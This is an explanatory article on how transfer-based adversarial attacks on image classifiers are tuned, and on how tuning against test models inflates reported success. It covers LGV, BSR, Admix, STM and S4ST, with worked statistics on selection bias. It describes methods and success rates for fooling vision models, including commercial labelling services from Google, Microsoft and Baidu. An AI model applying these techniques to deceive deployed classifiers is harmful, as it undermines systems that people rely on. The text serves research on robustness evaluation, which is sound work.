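The separation did not cover every decision. Gubri and colleagues used the test targets to study how success changes during training and to compare seven ways of reducing sharpness. They then took SAM and two variants forward to the main comparison. This is normal in research, and they report all three methods. But a reader who picks AGSAM because it came top is using the test targets to choose, so its 4.4-point lead over SAM on ImageNet deserves more caution than SAM's lead over early stopping.

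### LGV held out the images but not the targets

The 2022 paper that introduced LGV separates only the images. Gubri's doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (2023), includes the work from both papers as chapters.

LGV makes 40 surrogates from one trained network. It continues training for ten more epochs at a high, constant learning rate and saves the weights four times per epoch. Each step of the attack follows the gradient of one surrogate, so the attack itself takes about as much computation as attacking a single network. Against eight ImageNet models, with perturbations limited to 4/255, LGV raised the average success rate from 23.1% with the original surrogate to 70.9%. The best combination of existing techniques averaged 57.4%.

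In *LGV*, Gubri and colleagues chose the settings by what they call cross-validation. They crafted adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet training images, separate from the test images, and compared success for different learning rates, numbers of epochs and numbers of attack steps. They attacked the same eight models in these trials as in the final results. As a safeguard, they chose one value of each setting for all eight, since a real attacker would not know the target's architecture.

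Tuning an attack against its target models reveals information about them even when the tuning uses separate images, because the best setting depends partly on the model under attack. LGV, for example, worked best with a learning rate of 0.05 against ResNet-50 and related models, but 0.1 against both Inception models. An attacker would have needed 2,000 queries per setting on each target to find this difference the same way.

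The leakage probably did little harm. LGV improved transfer reliably for learning rates anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, and a single value chosen as a compromise across targets cannot fit any of them closely. LGV's lead over existing techniques was also far larger than a slightly better learning rate would explain.

### A setting that slipped through

*Going Further* inherited one of these choices, the number of attack steps. Its basic attack takes 50 steps of size ε/10, and it says that two earlier papers, one of them *LGV*, tuned these settings on a separate set of validation targets. But the appendix to *LGV* shows that the number of steps came from trials on the eight models for which it reports results. All eight are among the ten ImageNet test targets in *Going Further*, so the inherited setting brought information about the test targets into a study designed to exclude it.

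This is unlikely to have changed the results. With an ordinary surrogate, success levelled off at around 50 steps against all eight models, so nearby values should do about as well. Every surrogate in the later comparison also used 50 steps. The choice had originally favoured the ordinary surrogate, because LGV's success against the Inception models was already falling by step 50. The team kept 50 to be fair to the baseline.

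The two papers also allow a rough comparison of tuning with and without separate targets. *LGV* tuned rival techniques as well as its own. The first version of *Going Further* tuned most of the same techniques on six separate ImageNet models. The table shows the settings each paper chose and the average success rates, in per cent, on the eight models that the two papers share.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | Settings in *LGV* | Settings in *Going Further* | Success in *LGV* | Success in *Going Further* |
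|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 50 steps | 50 steps | 23.1 | 21.5 |
| Momentum | μ = 0.9 | μ = 1.2 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| Random resizing (DI) | applied 50% of the time | applied 80% of the time | 47.1 | 56.8 |
| Ghost networks | random range ±0.22 | random range ±0.30 | 33.6 | 34.1 |
| Skip gradient method | decay 0.2 | decay 0.2 | 39.0 | 35.1 |
| LGV | rate 0.05, 10 epochs | rate 0.05, 5 epochs | 70.9 | 65.5 |

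Random resizing did nearly ten points better with the settings chosen on separate models, which also allowed slightly stronger resizing. LGV's lead over it shrank from 23.8 points to 8.7. Much else differed between the experiments, including the surrogates, the software and the number of LGV epochs, so the settings may account for only part of the change. Still, tuning on the reported targets did not guarantee the competing methods their best results, and searching too few values can hurt a method's results more than leakage improves them.

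*Going Further* may not have retuned LGV. Its appendix has a validation plot for each of the other techniques but none for LGV, and LGV's learning rate is still 0.05. If Gubri and colleagues reused the earlier value, LGV's learning rate was chosen on eight of the ten test targets, while the other techniques were tuned on separate models.

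## Four attacks re-tuned on eight validation models and tested on eight others

In the experiment on ρ, success was higher on the test targets than on the validation targets at every setting, which hid any selection optimism. A later experiment, in *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (Liang and Pun, 2025), has enough comparisons to look for it. Liang and Pun re-tuned four published attacks on eight validation targets and measured the results on eight test targets, for 32 combinations of attack, surrogate and number of steps. Re-tuning raised the average success rate by 1.6 points on the validation targets and by 0.9 on the test targets. Knowing how large a gap luck alone could produce helps to interpret this difference.

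### The best of K scores

Suppose a researcher compares K settings that all have the same average success rate p over all the models an attacker might face. The measured score of setting k is p + eₖ, where the error eₖ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the researcher keeps the setting with the highest score, that score exceeds p on average by E[max eₖ], the expected value of the largest error.

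For any positive number t,

exp( t · E[max eₖ] ) ≤ E[ exp(t · max eₖ) ] ≤ Σ E[ exp(t · eₖ) ] = K · exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average. The second holds because the largest of K positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, and the last is a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

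E[max eₖ] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, which leaves

E[max eₖ] ≤ σ√(2 ln K).

This limit is loose for a small search. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the true excess for independent errors at about 1.03σ with four candidates and 1.77σ with 16, compared with limits of 1.67σ and 2.35σ. With 20 settings, the true excess is 1.87σ and the limit is 2.45σ. Both grow slowly with the number of settings. Going from 20 settings to 400 raises the limit by only 41%, so the size of σ usually matters more than the number of settings.

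### Eight target models are a small sample

Much of σ comes from the choice of target models, because a setting can suit some models better than others. *GADT* (2024), for example, suggests that small changes to the image may be enough against a simple network such as VGG-16, while Inception-v3 may need larger ones.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings on eight targets, and that a setting's success on any one target typically departs by 6 points from what its average would predict. (A target that is hard to fool lowers every setting's score alike, so it does not affect which one wins and can be left out.) Averaging over eight targets gives

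σ = 6/√8 ≈ 2.1 points,

and the expected excess is 1.87 × 2.1, or about 4 points. The researcher would seem to have found a setting 4 points better than the rest, and on new targets the whole advantage would disappear.

Using more images barely reduces the excess. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 50%, sampling adds an error of about 1.6 points to each measured rate. If those errors are independent, σ rises from 2.12 to 2.19 and the expected excess from 4.0 to 4.1 points. Using a million images would remove the added 0.1 point but leave the other 4, because it would only give a more precise measure of how well each setting suits these eight models. Using 32 targets instead of eight would halve the excess, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 125, since (1.87 × 6)² ≈ 125.

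Related targets count for less. If the departures on any two targets have correlation r, then M targets are worth only

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.3, eight targets are worth about 2.6, and the expected excess rises from 4 points to 7. Four ResNets of different depths may all favour the same setting for the same reason, so the third and fourth add little information. But if the attacker's real target is also a ResNet, the preference they share will carry over to it, and then it isn't an error at all.

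The assumption that all the settings are equally good is the worst case. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of s, Hu and Tang's model gives an excess of

1.87 · σ² / √(s² + σ²)

for 20 settings. With σ at 2.1 points and s also at 2.1, the winner's score is about 2.8 points too high, but the winner really is about 2.8 points better than the average setting. With s at 6 points the excess falls to 1.3 and the real advantage grows to more than 10. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among options in randomised experiments, found the same pattern in simulations. The bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, and some corrections for it overshot and made the winner look worse than it was.

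Neighbouring settings on a grid also tend to have correlated errors. An attack that adds 40% of another image behaves much like one that adds 42%, so testing 20 neighbouring values gives fewer than 20 independent chances of a good score by luck.

### The same bias elsewhere in machine learning

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that a search for the best settings can overfit just as training can. They argue that low variance in the score used for selection matters at least as much as the lack of bias that researchers often want. In a transfer attack, the average over eight validation targets may be an unbiased estimate for each setting and still mislead when used to pick the best one.

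Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much language-model leaderboards overstate the top model's score. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, more than the typical margin by which a new leader overtook the old one in 2025. The overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. When a transfer attack is evaluated, the target models take the place of the tasks, and eight is very few.

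Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. When the same 16 questions were reused throughout, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Reuse is also a problem for test sets. Hu and Tang cite 2015 work by Dwork and colleagues and by Blum and Hardt on how far results can drift when researchers keep consulting the same held-out data. If researchers try many new attacks on the same eight test targets and publish the ones that do well, those targets gradually become validation targets, even if nobody tunes a setting on them.

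### Attacks that transform the image

All four of the attacks that Liang and Pun re-tuned alter the image at random before computing each gradient. At every step the attacker makes N altered copies of the current image and averages their gradients:

ḡ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L( s(T(xₜ; z)), y )

Here s is the surrogate, T is the random transformation and z sets its strength. The momentum attack uses ḡ in place of a single gradient. The transformation affects only the gradients, so the image sent to the target is not shuffled or restyled.

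The usual explanation is that a surrogate with a transformation in front of it acts as a slightly different classifier. Averaging over many random transformations is then a cheap substitute for attacking many surrogates, and the result depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them. Random resizing and the alterations in TA-Bench's winning combination belong to this family. The four re-tuned attacks use more elaborate changes:

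- Admix adds a faint copy of an image from another class, at strength η, and keeps the original label. It also averages over several darkened versions of the mixture.
- SSIM, which some papers call SSM or S²IM, adds noise, converts the image to frequencies, multiplies each frequency component by a random number between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, and converts it back.
- STM repaints the image in a random artistic style with a neural network, blends the result half and half with the original, and adds noise of up to β times the perturbation budget.
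- BSR cuts the image into b × b blocks, shuffles them and rotates each by a random angle of up to r degrees.

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues compared the four attacks using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten steps. Against Swin, the momentum attack alone succeeded 28.1% of the time, Admix 58.2%, SSIM 75.7%, STM 77.5% and BSR 84.7%. OPS, a newer attack in the same family, reached 96.3%. Some of the improvement over momentum alone comes from extra computation, since the four attacks normally average 15 or 20 gradients per step.

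### Where the official settings came from

Wang, He and colleagues (2023) introduced BSR in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, using 2 × 2 blocks and a maximum angle of 24°. They chose both values by crafting examples on Inception-v3 with ten steps and measuring success on six other models, all of which also appear in their main results. Success rose as the angle increased to 24° and then declined. This is the same kind of target leakage as in the original momentum experiments, though BSR's lead over earlier attacks was large. From Inception-v3, it fooled Inception-v4 96.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the best of the five rivals.

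STM used a target more directly. A restyled image can confuse the surrogate, so Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, trained the style-transfer network further until four classifiers could recognise its output. This training needs gradients from all four, including Inception-v4, which is also one of the reported targets. But it seems to have given little special advantage against Inception-v4. Without the blending step, the extra training raised success by 14.1 points on Inception-v4 and by 15.0 on Inception-ResNet-v2, which was not one of the four.

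Later researchers usually copy such official values. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) still uses the original papers' settings for every attack in its comparison. Liang and Pun object to this habit because the best setting depends on the surrogate, the number of steps and whether the attack is targeted.

### Success rises and then falls

To support that claim, they first swept the strength of five simple transformations: shifting, block shuffling, rotation, noise and resizing. They used ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S/16 as surrogates, with two targets for each, and ran the attacks for 2 to 500 steps.

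In nearly every case, success rose with the strength of the transformation up to a point and then fell. The best strength usually increased with the number of steps. With resizing from ViT-S/16, for example, two strengths gave similar success against the transformer XCiT-S after 2 steps but not after 500. When the image could shrink to no less than 90% of its size, success was 57.0% after 2 steps and 55.9% after 500. When it could shrink to half its size, success rose from 59.9% to 71.2%.

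The ranking of transformations also changed with the number of steps. Against Wide ResNet-50, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and each transformation at its best strength, noise reached 76.0% after 2 steps and shifting 68.7%. After 500 steps, shifting reached 98.0% and noise 88.5%. Most papers in this field compare attacks at 10 steps, so their rankings may not hold for an attacker who runs more.

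Liang and Pun explain the rise and fall by how models are distributed around the surrogate. A weak transformation imitates only models that behave almost exactly like the surrogate. A stronger one imitates a wider range, but realistic models become sparser further from the surrogate, so more of the gradients come from imitations that resemble no real classifier and only add noise. This explanation fits the curves, but Liang and Pun measured only how far each transformation moves the surrogate's predictions, not where real models lie, so the claim that realistic models become sparser remains a conjecture.

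### A faster search, and how it can fail

If a curve has a single peak, the attacker can search it without trying every value. Liang and Pun propose a bisection in which the attacker scores a hyperparameter's lowest and highest values on the validation targets, moves the worse end to the midpoint, and repeats. For the 21 values of Admix's η, this takes five rounds and six evaluations. The attacker tunes multiple hyperparameters one at a time, so the number of evaluations is proportional to n log₂ m for n hyperparameters with m values each, compared with mⁿ for a full grid.

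Scoring fewer settings also reduces how much chance inflates the best score. If all the settings are equally good, the best score is expected to exceed the mean by 1.27σ with six settings and by 1.89σ with 21.

This search can miss the peak even when the curve has only one. Suppose success is 50% at the lowest value, climbs slowly to 62% three quarters of the way along, and drops to 45% at the highest. Because success is higher at the lowest value than at the highest, the search discards the upper half of the range, including the peak. Comparing two neighbouring values near the middle would avoid this mistake, because whether success rises or falls between them shows on which side the peak lies. The number of evaluations would still grow only with log₂ m. Measured curves can also have small dips. For one image that Liang and Pun attacked with increasing amounts of noise, the target's confidence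 in the true class fell from 36.2% to 4.2%, rose to 9.8%, fell again to 5.5% and then climbed to 39.6%. They suggest a few extra grid steps after the bisection to allow for such fluctuations.

None of this affects their main results, because they found the reported settings with an ordinary grid search. They tried 21 values of η for Admix, seven of ρ for SSIM and eight of β for STM. For BSR they tried nine block counts at 24° and then eight angles with the best block count, or 17 settings instead of the 72 in a full grid.

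### The two groups of models

The validation targets and the test targets each comprise four convolutional networks and four transformers or related designs.

| | Validation targets | Test targets |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | DenseNet-161, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B0, Xception-71 | ConvNeXt-B, VGG-19, Inception-ResNet-v2, RegNet-X |
| Transformers and related designs | ViT-B/32, XCiT-S, Visformer-S, PoolFormer-M36 | ViT-B/8, Swin-B, ConvFormer-B36, CAFormer-M36 |

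The validation and test groups are less alike than those in *Going Further*, where most test targets were closely related to a validation target. Here the two ViTs are closely related, and PoolFormer, ConvFormer and CAFormer share a general design, but ConvNeXt and VGG-19 have no obvious counterpart. Liang and Pun picked the four convolutional test targets at random. They also kept the test targets out of their exploratory work, since all four targets in the sweeps of simple transformations belong to the validation group.

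The paper separates the models used for tuning and testing, but not the images. It describes a single image set, from the 2017 competition, and one random seed for the main experiments. If the same images were used for tuning and testing, hyperparameters that happened to suit those images would raise success on both groups of models, and the difference in success between the groups would not reveal this.

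Wang, He and colleagues chose BSR's official settings on six models, including Inception-ResNet-v2, which is also one of the test targets here. If this had any effect, it favoured the official version over the re-tuned one.

### What re-tuning gained

Liang and Pun tuned each attack separately for each combination of surrogate (ResNet-50 or ViT-S/16) and step count (2, 10, 50 or 100). The perturbation budget was 16/255 throughout. The table averages the eight untargeted comparisons for each attack and gives gains over the official settings in percentage points.

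| Attack | Official setting | Re-tuned for ResNet-50, 100 steps | Mean gain, validation | Mean gain, test | Comparisons that fell on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | η = 0.20 | η = 0.48 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1 of 8 |
| SSIM | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 3 of 8 |
| STM | β = 2.0 | β = 2.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 4 of 8 |
| BSR | 2 × 2 blocks, 24° | 4 × 4 blocks, 60° | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 of 8 |
| All four | | | 1.6 | 0.9 | 9 of 32 |

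Re-tuning clearly helped Admix, whose official η was far too low for these surrogates. With ResNet-50 and ten steps, raising η to 0.40 added 5.1 points on the test targets. At 50 steps the best η was 0.50, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have done better. On average, SSIM and STM gained nothing on the test targets.

Liang and Pun present one of BSR's results as representative. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 100 steps, re-tuning raised BSR's average success on the test targets by 3.2 points to 90.7%. But this is the largest of BSR's eight untargeted gains on those targets. The average gain, 1.1 points, is a better guide to what to expect from re-tuning BSR with another surrogate or number of steps.

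### Reading the gap

A little over half of the average validation gain carried over to the test targets. Success fell on the test targets in nine of the 32 comparisons and never fell on the validation targets, but that contrast is less striking than it sounds. For Admix, SSIM and STM, the official value was one of the values in the search. If no other value did better on the validation targets, the search would simply return the official one, as it did twice for SSIM. A fall was therefore impossible there by construction. (BSR's angle search skipped 24°, so a small fall was possible, but none occurred.)

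With ResNet-50 and ten steps, the search selected β = 2.4 for STM over the official 2.0. Their success rates on the validation targets were within a tenth of a point of each other, so the choice was a matter of chance. On the test targets, switching to 2.4 lowered success by 1.7 points. A researcher could avoid some of these losses by keeping the official value unless another beats it by a clear margin.

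Selection optimism probably accounts for part of the 0.7-point gap, but the two groups of models also differ. BSR gained more on the test targets than on the validation targets, whereas selection optimism would produce the opposite on average. One likely reason is that BSR had more room to improve on the test targets. With ResNet-50 and 100 steps, the official version fooled the validation targets 90.1% of the time and the test targets 87.5%. For SSIM from ViT-S/16, by contrast, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 gained less than a point on the validation targets and lost more than one and a half on the test targets, at both 50 and 100 steps. These two results involve the same change to the same attack, so they hardly count as separate evidence, and a lower ρ may simply work better on the test targets.

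If luck explained the whole gap, the noise would be fairly small. With eight independent and equally good settings, an excess of 0.7 points corresponds to a σ of about half a point and a spread across targets of about 1.5 points, much smaller than the 6 points in the worked example. This is only a rough indication, because the settings were neither independent nor equally good.

Swapping the two groups would help separate luck from real differences between them. Tuning on the second group and testing on the first would reverse the effect of any lasting difference, but selection optimism would still make the tuning group look better. Averaging the two gaps would roughly cancel the difference and leave the optimism. Splitting the 16 models at random many times would be better still, and would require only the success rate of every setting on all 16 models, not new adversarial examples. Xu and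 colleagues did the same with benchmark tasks, ranking language models on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half, over 200 random splits per benchmark.

### Larger gains in targeted attacks

The biggest improvement came in targeted attacks, which must make the classifier predict a particular class. Liang and Pun used class 100 as the target for every image and ran 200 steps. With ResNet-50 as the source model, re-tuning BSR to 5 × 5 blocks and 40° raised its average success on the test models by 13.9 points, from 20.2% to 34.1%.

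| Test target | Official BSR | Re-tuned BSR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 15.7 | 49.8 | 34.1 |
| RegNet-X | 42.3 | 69.4 | 27.1 |
| ConvFormer-B36 | 21.4 | 33.3 | 11.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.1 | 58.8 | 10.7 |
| CAFormer-M36 | 18.5 | 28.7 | 10.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| ViT-B/8 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Swin-B | 4.9 | 9.6 | 4.7 |

Every target became easier to fool, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck, but its size is much less certain. VGG-19 and RegNet-X account for more than half of the total gain, and without them the average gain would be 8.3 points. The gains have a standard deviation of 10.8 points across the eight models, so the standard error of their average is about 3.8 points. If the two settings contribute equally and independently to that spread, each has a setting-by-target spread of about 7.6 points, so the 6 points in the worked example are realistic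 for an attack like this one.

The other targeted attacks improved much less. From ResNet-50, Admix gained 0.8 points, STM gained 0.3, and SSIM kept its official setting. From ViT-S/16, BSR gained 2.5 points and the rest gained at most 0.6. Liang and Pun do not report targeted success on the validation targets, so readers cannot compute the gap for these attacks. They also tuned and tested on the same target class. Different settings might work better for another class, so the gains might not hold there.

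The best settings for targeted and untargeted attacks often differed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best η for Admix was 0.36 in the targeted attack and 0.48 in the 100-step untargeted attack, and the best β for STM was 1.6 and 2.8, respectively. Using a setting tuned for one task on the other could therefore lose much of the benefit of tuning.

### Hardened targets and several surrogates

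Liang and Pun also ran the re-tuned untargeted attacks against eight adversarially trained models. At 100 steps, the gain averaged across the eight models ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points, depending on the attack and surrogate, with a mean of about 1.0. At ten steps, it ranged from 0 to 2.0, with a mean of about 0.6. The attacks remained weak, and the strongest, STM from ResNet-50 with 100 steps, reached a success rate of 24.1%. Even that figure may overstate the attack's effect, since it counts any wrong prediction and Liang and Pun do not mention removing images that a model already got wrong.

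With ResNet-50 and 100 steps, raising STM's β from 2.0 to the new setting of 2.8 lowered average success by 1.4 points on the ordinary test targets. On the hardened targets, the same change raised average success by 2.1 points and improved the result on all eight.

Re-tuning made less difference when the attacks used three surrogates together. Liang and Pun tested a set of three ResNets and a set of three vision transformers, both at 100 steps. The gains over the official settings averaged 0.7 points on the validation targets and 0.8 on the test targets, and none of the eight comparisons showed a drop on either group. Most of the improvement again came from Admix.

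The extra surrogates helped far more than the tuning. With its official η and ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, Admix fooled the test targets 55.8% of the time. Re-tuning η raised that to 59.1%, while keeping the official η and adding ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 as surrogates raised it to 80.4%.

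## Tuning on the surrogate alone

Extra models help a transfer attacker both as additional surrogates and as validation targets, but an attacker with only one model has to tune on that model. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) set out to tune a targeted attack on a single ResNet-50, with no feedback from any other network.

They complain that even attacks needing no extra data "still require leveraging feedback from black-box models to tune their parameters". In one comparison, they list twelve published attacks and mark all of them as tuned with the help of the target models. This is true of BSR and the momentum attack, as described above.

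An attack's success rate on the surrogate is a poor score for tuning its hyperparameters, because it is close to 100% for nearly every iterative attack. Liu and colleagues propose two replacements, self-alignment and self-transferability.

### Self-alignment

The starting point is an attack that combines momentum with a slight blurring of the gradient. Without any image transformation, it transfers badly, reaching the chosen class on 1.3% of attempts against convolutional networks and 0.3% against transformers. The attack changes the surrogate's prediction, but the target still classifies the image as the original object.

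To measure this, Liu and colleagues compare features, the list of numbers a network computes just before it scores the classes. They take 1,000 images, find each image's 100 nearest neighbours in one set of features, and count how many of those are also among its 100 nearest in another set:

alignment = average over images of |N(a) ∩ N(b)| / 100,

where N(a) and N(b) are the two sets of neighbours. If 42 of the 100 neighbours match, that image scores 0.42.

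| Features compared | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Surrogate and targets, clean images | 0.42 |
| Targets, clean and adversarial images | 0.32 |
| Surrogate and targets, adversarial images | 0.12 |
| Surrogate, clean and adversarial images | 0.10 |

Two random sets of 100 drawn from the other 999 images would share about ten, so chance alone would give an overlap of 0.10. The attack has erased the surrogate's original representation of the images but left much of the targets' representations intact.

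Shrinking an adversarial image can move the surrogate's features back towards those of the clean image. The surrogate then responds to the shrunken image roughly as the target responds to the adversarial one, so a gradient computed on the shrunken image has to work against a model that still recognises the original object. Self-alignment measures how far a transformation moves the features back by comparing the surrogate's features for the transformed adversarial images with its features for the clean ones, so it needs no other model.

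Liu and colleagues measured how well 12 basic transformations restored the features, testing each at many strengths. Seven were geometric, such as rotation, scaling and cropping, and five changed colours or brightness. Among the geometric changes, scaling restored them best and worked over the widest range of strengths. When the team then measured the alignment between the transformed surrogate and real targets, the curves looked much the same. They therefore built their attack around scaling.

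### Self-transferability

The other measure is the one that chose the settings. It puts a transformation in front of the surrogate and asks whether the finished adversarial image still works. Write f(x, t) for the surrogate's probability that image x belongs to the chosen class t, and Rₛ for a transformation of strength s. Then

self-transferability = average over x and s of [ f(Rₛ(x′), t) − f(Rₛ(x), t) ].

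The subtraction removes any probability that the clean image would have received anyway.

Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a zebra to be classified as a golf ball. Without rotation, the surrogate assigns "golf ball" a probability of 0.99 under setting A and 0.97 under setting B. After rotations of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 for A's image, and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 for B's. If the clean photograph's golf-ball probability is always zero, self-transferability is 0.50 for A and 0.80 for B. The attacker would choose B, although A scores slightly higher without rotation. Liu and colleagues average over 100 strengths for each transformation.

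As in transformation-based attacks generally, the transformed surrogate stands in for other classifiers, but here it also serves as a makeshift validation target.

S4ST crafts its images through scaling and other changes, then scores them by how well they survive similar changes. A setting can therefore score well because the crafting resembles the test, even if it transfers no better to a real network.

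### A hundred trials on 50 images

The attack has three parts. The base part picks a random scale between 1/r and r. A scale below 1 shrinks the image and pads it with zeros, while a scale above 1 crops a patch and enlarges it to full size. The second part sometimes applies one more transformation from a small pool, and the third splits the image into blocks and scales them separately. The attack has four settings: r, which sets the range of scales; the probability pᵣ of scaling; the probability of the extra transformation; and a number m that controls the blocks, with m = 1 leaving the image whole.

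These settings interact, so Liu and colleagues searched them jointly with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next combination. They scored each combination by its self-transferability, averaged over all 12 basic transformations. The search ran 100 trials on 50 images and took about 2 hours and 15 minutes on one graphics card, or 1.6 seconds per image per trial, close to the 1.45 seconds it takes to craft a single image. The same search on one real target would have used at least 5,000 queries.

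With only 50 images, the best of 100 trials probably ranked first partly by luck. The attacker may therefore get somewhat worse settings than the search could have found, but this does not inflate the reported success rate, which is measured on other models.

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the tuned attack averaged 83.0% targeted success over 14 ImageNet models, compared with 68.8% for H-Aug, the best competing attack, and 60.0% for BSR. The base part alone averaged 58.2%. The full attack also adds the extra transformations and the blocks, so the 24.8-point gap between the two does not isolate the effect of tuning.

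The settings found on ResNet-50 also worked with other surrogates without a new search. The table shows the average targeted success rate in per cent, with the best competing attack chosen separately for each column.

| Surrogate | S4ST, convolutional targets | Best rival | S4ST, transformer targets | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (tuned) | 92.3 | 81.9 | 73.8 | 55.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 86.7 | 72.8 | 62.6 | 45.8 |
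| VGG-16 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 54.4 | 36.0 |
| ViT | 50.3 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 43.9 |

Settings that exploited some quirk of that one ResNet-50 would be unlikely to do so well from a vision transformer.

It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from the design rather than the search. All the attacks ran for 900 iterations, but the rivals seem to have kept strengths that their inventors chose for shorter runs. Liu and colleagues themselves noticed that random resizing did better at strengths outside the range earlier papers had tried, and Liang and Pun's re-tuning of BSR shows how much a targeted attack can gain from new settings. Running the same 100-trial search for H-Aug and BSR would settle the question, also without any queries.

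### Did the score track real transfer?

Liu and colleagues tested the measure on 12 existing attacks in 40 configurations. Eight attacks had one configuration each, and the other four had between five and ten, which differed in strength or in the number of blocks. For each configuration, they compared self-transferability on ResNet-50 with the average rise in the chosen class's probability on 14 black-box models. This average differs somewhat from the success rate, because a rise from 5% to 30% counts even if the model still predicts another class.

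Self-transferability under rotation, scaling and most other geometric changes correlated closely with transfer, both across different attacks and across strengths of the same attack. Self-transferability under colour changes was a poor guide to which attack transferred better, but it was useful for comparing strengths of the same attack for two attacks that themselves alter colour.

Three older rules of thumb did worse. Under these rules, an attack transfers better if its transformations raise the surrogate's loss more, shift the surrogate's attention further or produce larger gradients. Each rule could help set the strength of a single attack, but none was reliable for comparing different attacks.

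The evidence for the geometric scores is encouraging, but the 40 configurations range from attacks that almost never transfer to some that usually do. A score can rank such varied configurations well and still fail to separate two settings a point or two apart, as it must near the end of a search. The tuning score also averaged all 12 transformations, including the five colour changes that predicted poorly. Dropping those five would probably have improved the score, but the decision would have relied on black-box results. Liu and colleagues say they left such knowledge out of the tuning on natural images for that reason.

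### How strict was the blindness?

By their account, the search for the four settings used nothing but the surrogate. Several choices around it are less clear.

The attack runs for 900 iterations, three times the usual number for targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that strong transformations provide greater variety, rather than by measuring anything on the surrogate. They also plot success on the targets as the iterations increase, and the strong attacks improve considerably beyond 300. A reader cannot tell whether they chose 900 before or after seeing such curves. An attacker could reach the same number without testing on the targets by running the attack for as long as compute allows, but only by assuming that extra iterations do no harm. Extra iterations often harm weak attacks, as the basic iterative attack showed.

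There is a stronger case that the pool of extra transformations was chosen without using the black-box models. The team ran the base part at a range of strengths and looked for changes that scaling did not already cover. They had found on the surrogate that an attack that survives one geometric change tends to survive the others, and that the same is true of colour changes, but that the link between the two groups is weaker. Adding a colour change to scaling should therefore help more than adding another geometric one. An earlier version of the paper cites the comparison with the 14 black-box models as the guide for this step, but this may be a mistake, since the surrogate-only comparison fits the argument better.

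The use of blocks in S4ST relies more on results from other researchers' target models. Liu and colleagues adopted blocks in line with recent attacks such as BSR, which had become popular because they did well on black-box models, and the revised paper supports the choice with a black-box comparison. The momentum factor of 1 comes from Dong and colleagues, who studied it on models including Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Both are among the 14 models on which Liu and colleagues report success with S4ST.

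Liu and colleagues set aside the three rules of thumb because they correlated weakly with black-box transfer, and they present self-transferability as the measure that correlates well. This check is sound science, and the attack would be hard to trust without it, but choosing a measure by its results on black-box models brings a little information about those models into the tuning. S4ST had also been tested on its targets before the 2026 revision. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, from July 2024, had already presented an attack of that name with average targeted success of up to 79.8%.

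The search used no results from the target models, although some of the design choices did. This leakage is unlikely to explain much of the result, because a few yes-or-no choices can carry only a few bits of information, the lead over the best rival is 14.2 points, and any leakage in the rivals' settings would have helped the rivals. S4ST was also tested on three commercial image-labelling services, from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, which are unlikely to have influenced its design. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, it got them to return the chosen label or a listed near-synonym 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the runner-up, which had retrained its surrogate on 1.2 million ImageNet images.

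In one comparison, restricted to ten chosen classes, S4ST did worse than DRA, an attack that further trains the surrogate on ImageNet. Against two adversarially trained models, S4ST reached 18.1% and 28.3%, while DRA reached 73.4% and 71.8%. None of the four settings that Liu and colleagues searched would retrain the surrogate, so this kind of tuning could not have found that improvement.

### Trouble with faces

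On chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues used the ImageNet settings unchanged, and S4ST still did slightly better than its rivals. For face verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person), they repeated the search on a face-recognition surrogate, but the correlation between its score and actual transfer to four other face models was only 0.37.

A short calculation shows what a weak score costs. Suppose that, across settings, the score and the true success rate follow a joint normal distribution with correlation c, and that true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. An attacker who tries 100 random settings and keeps the one with the highest score gains on average

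c × 2.5 × 5 points

over a typical setting, where 2.5 is the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws. With c = 0.37 the gain is about 4.6 points, and with a perfect score it would be 12.5. (Bayesian optimisation does not choose its trials at random, so this is only a rough guide.) A poor score is better than none, but it wastes most of the search.

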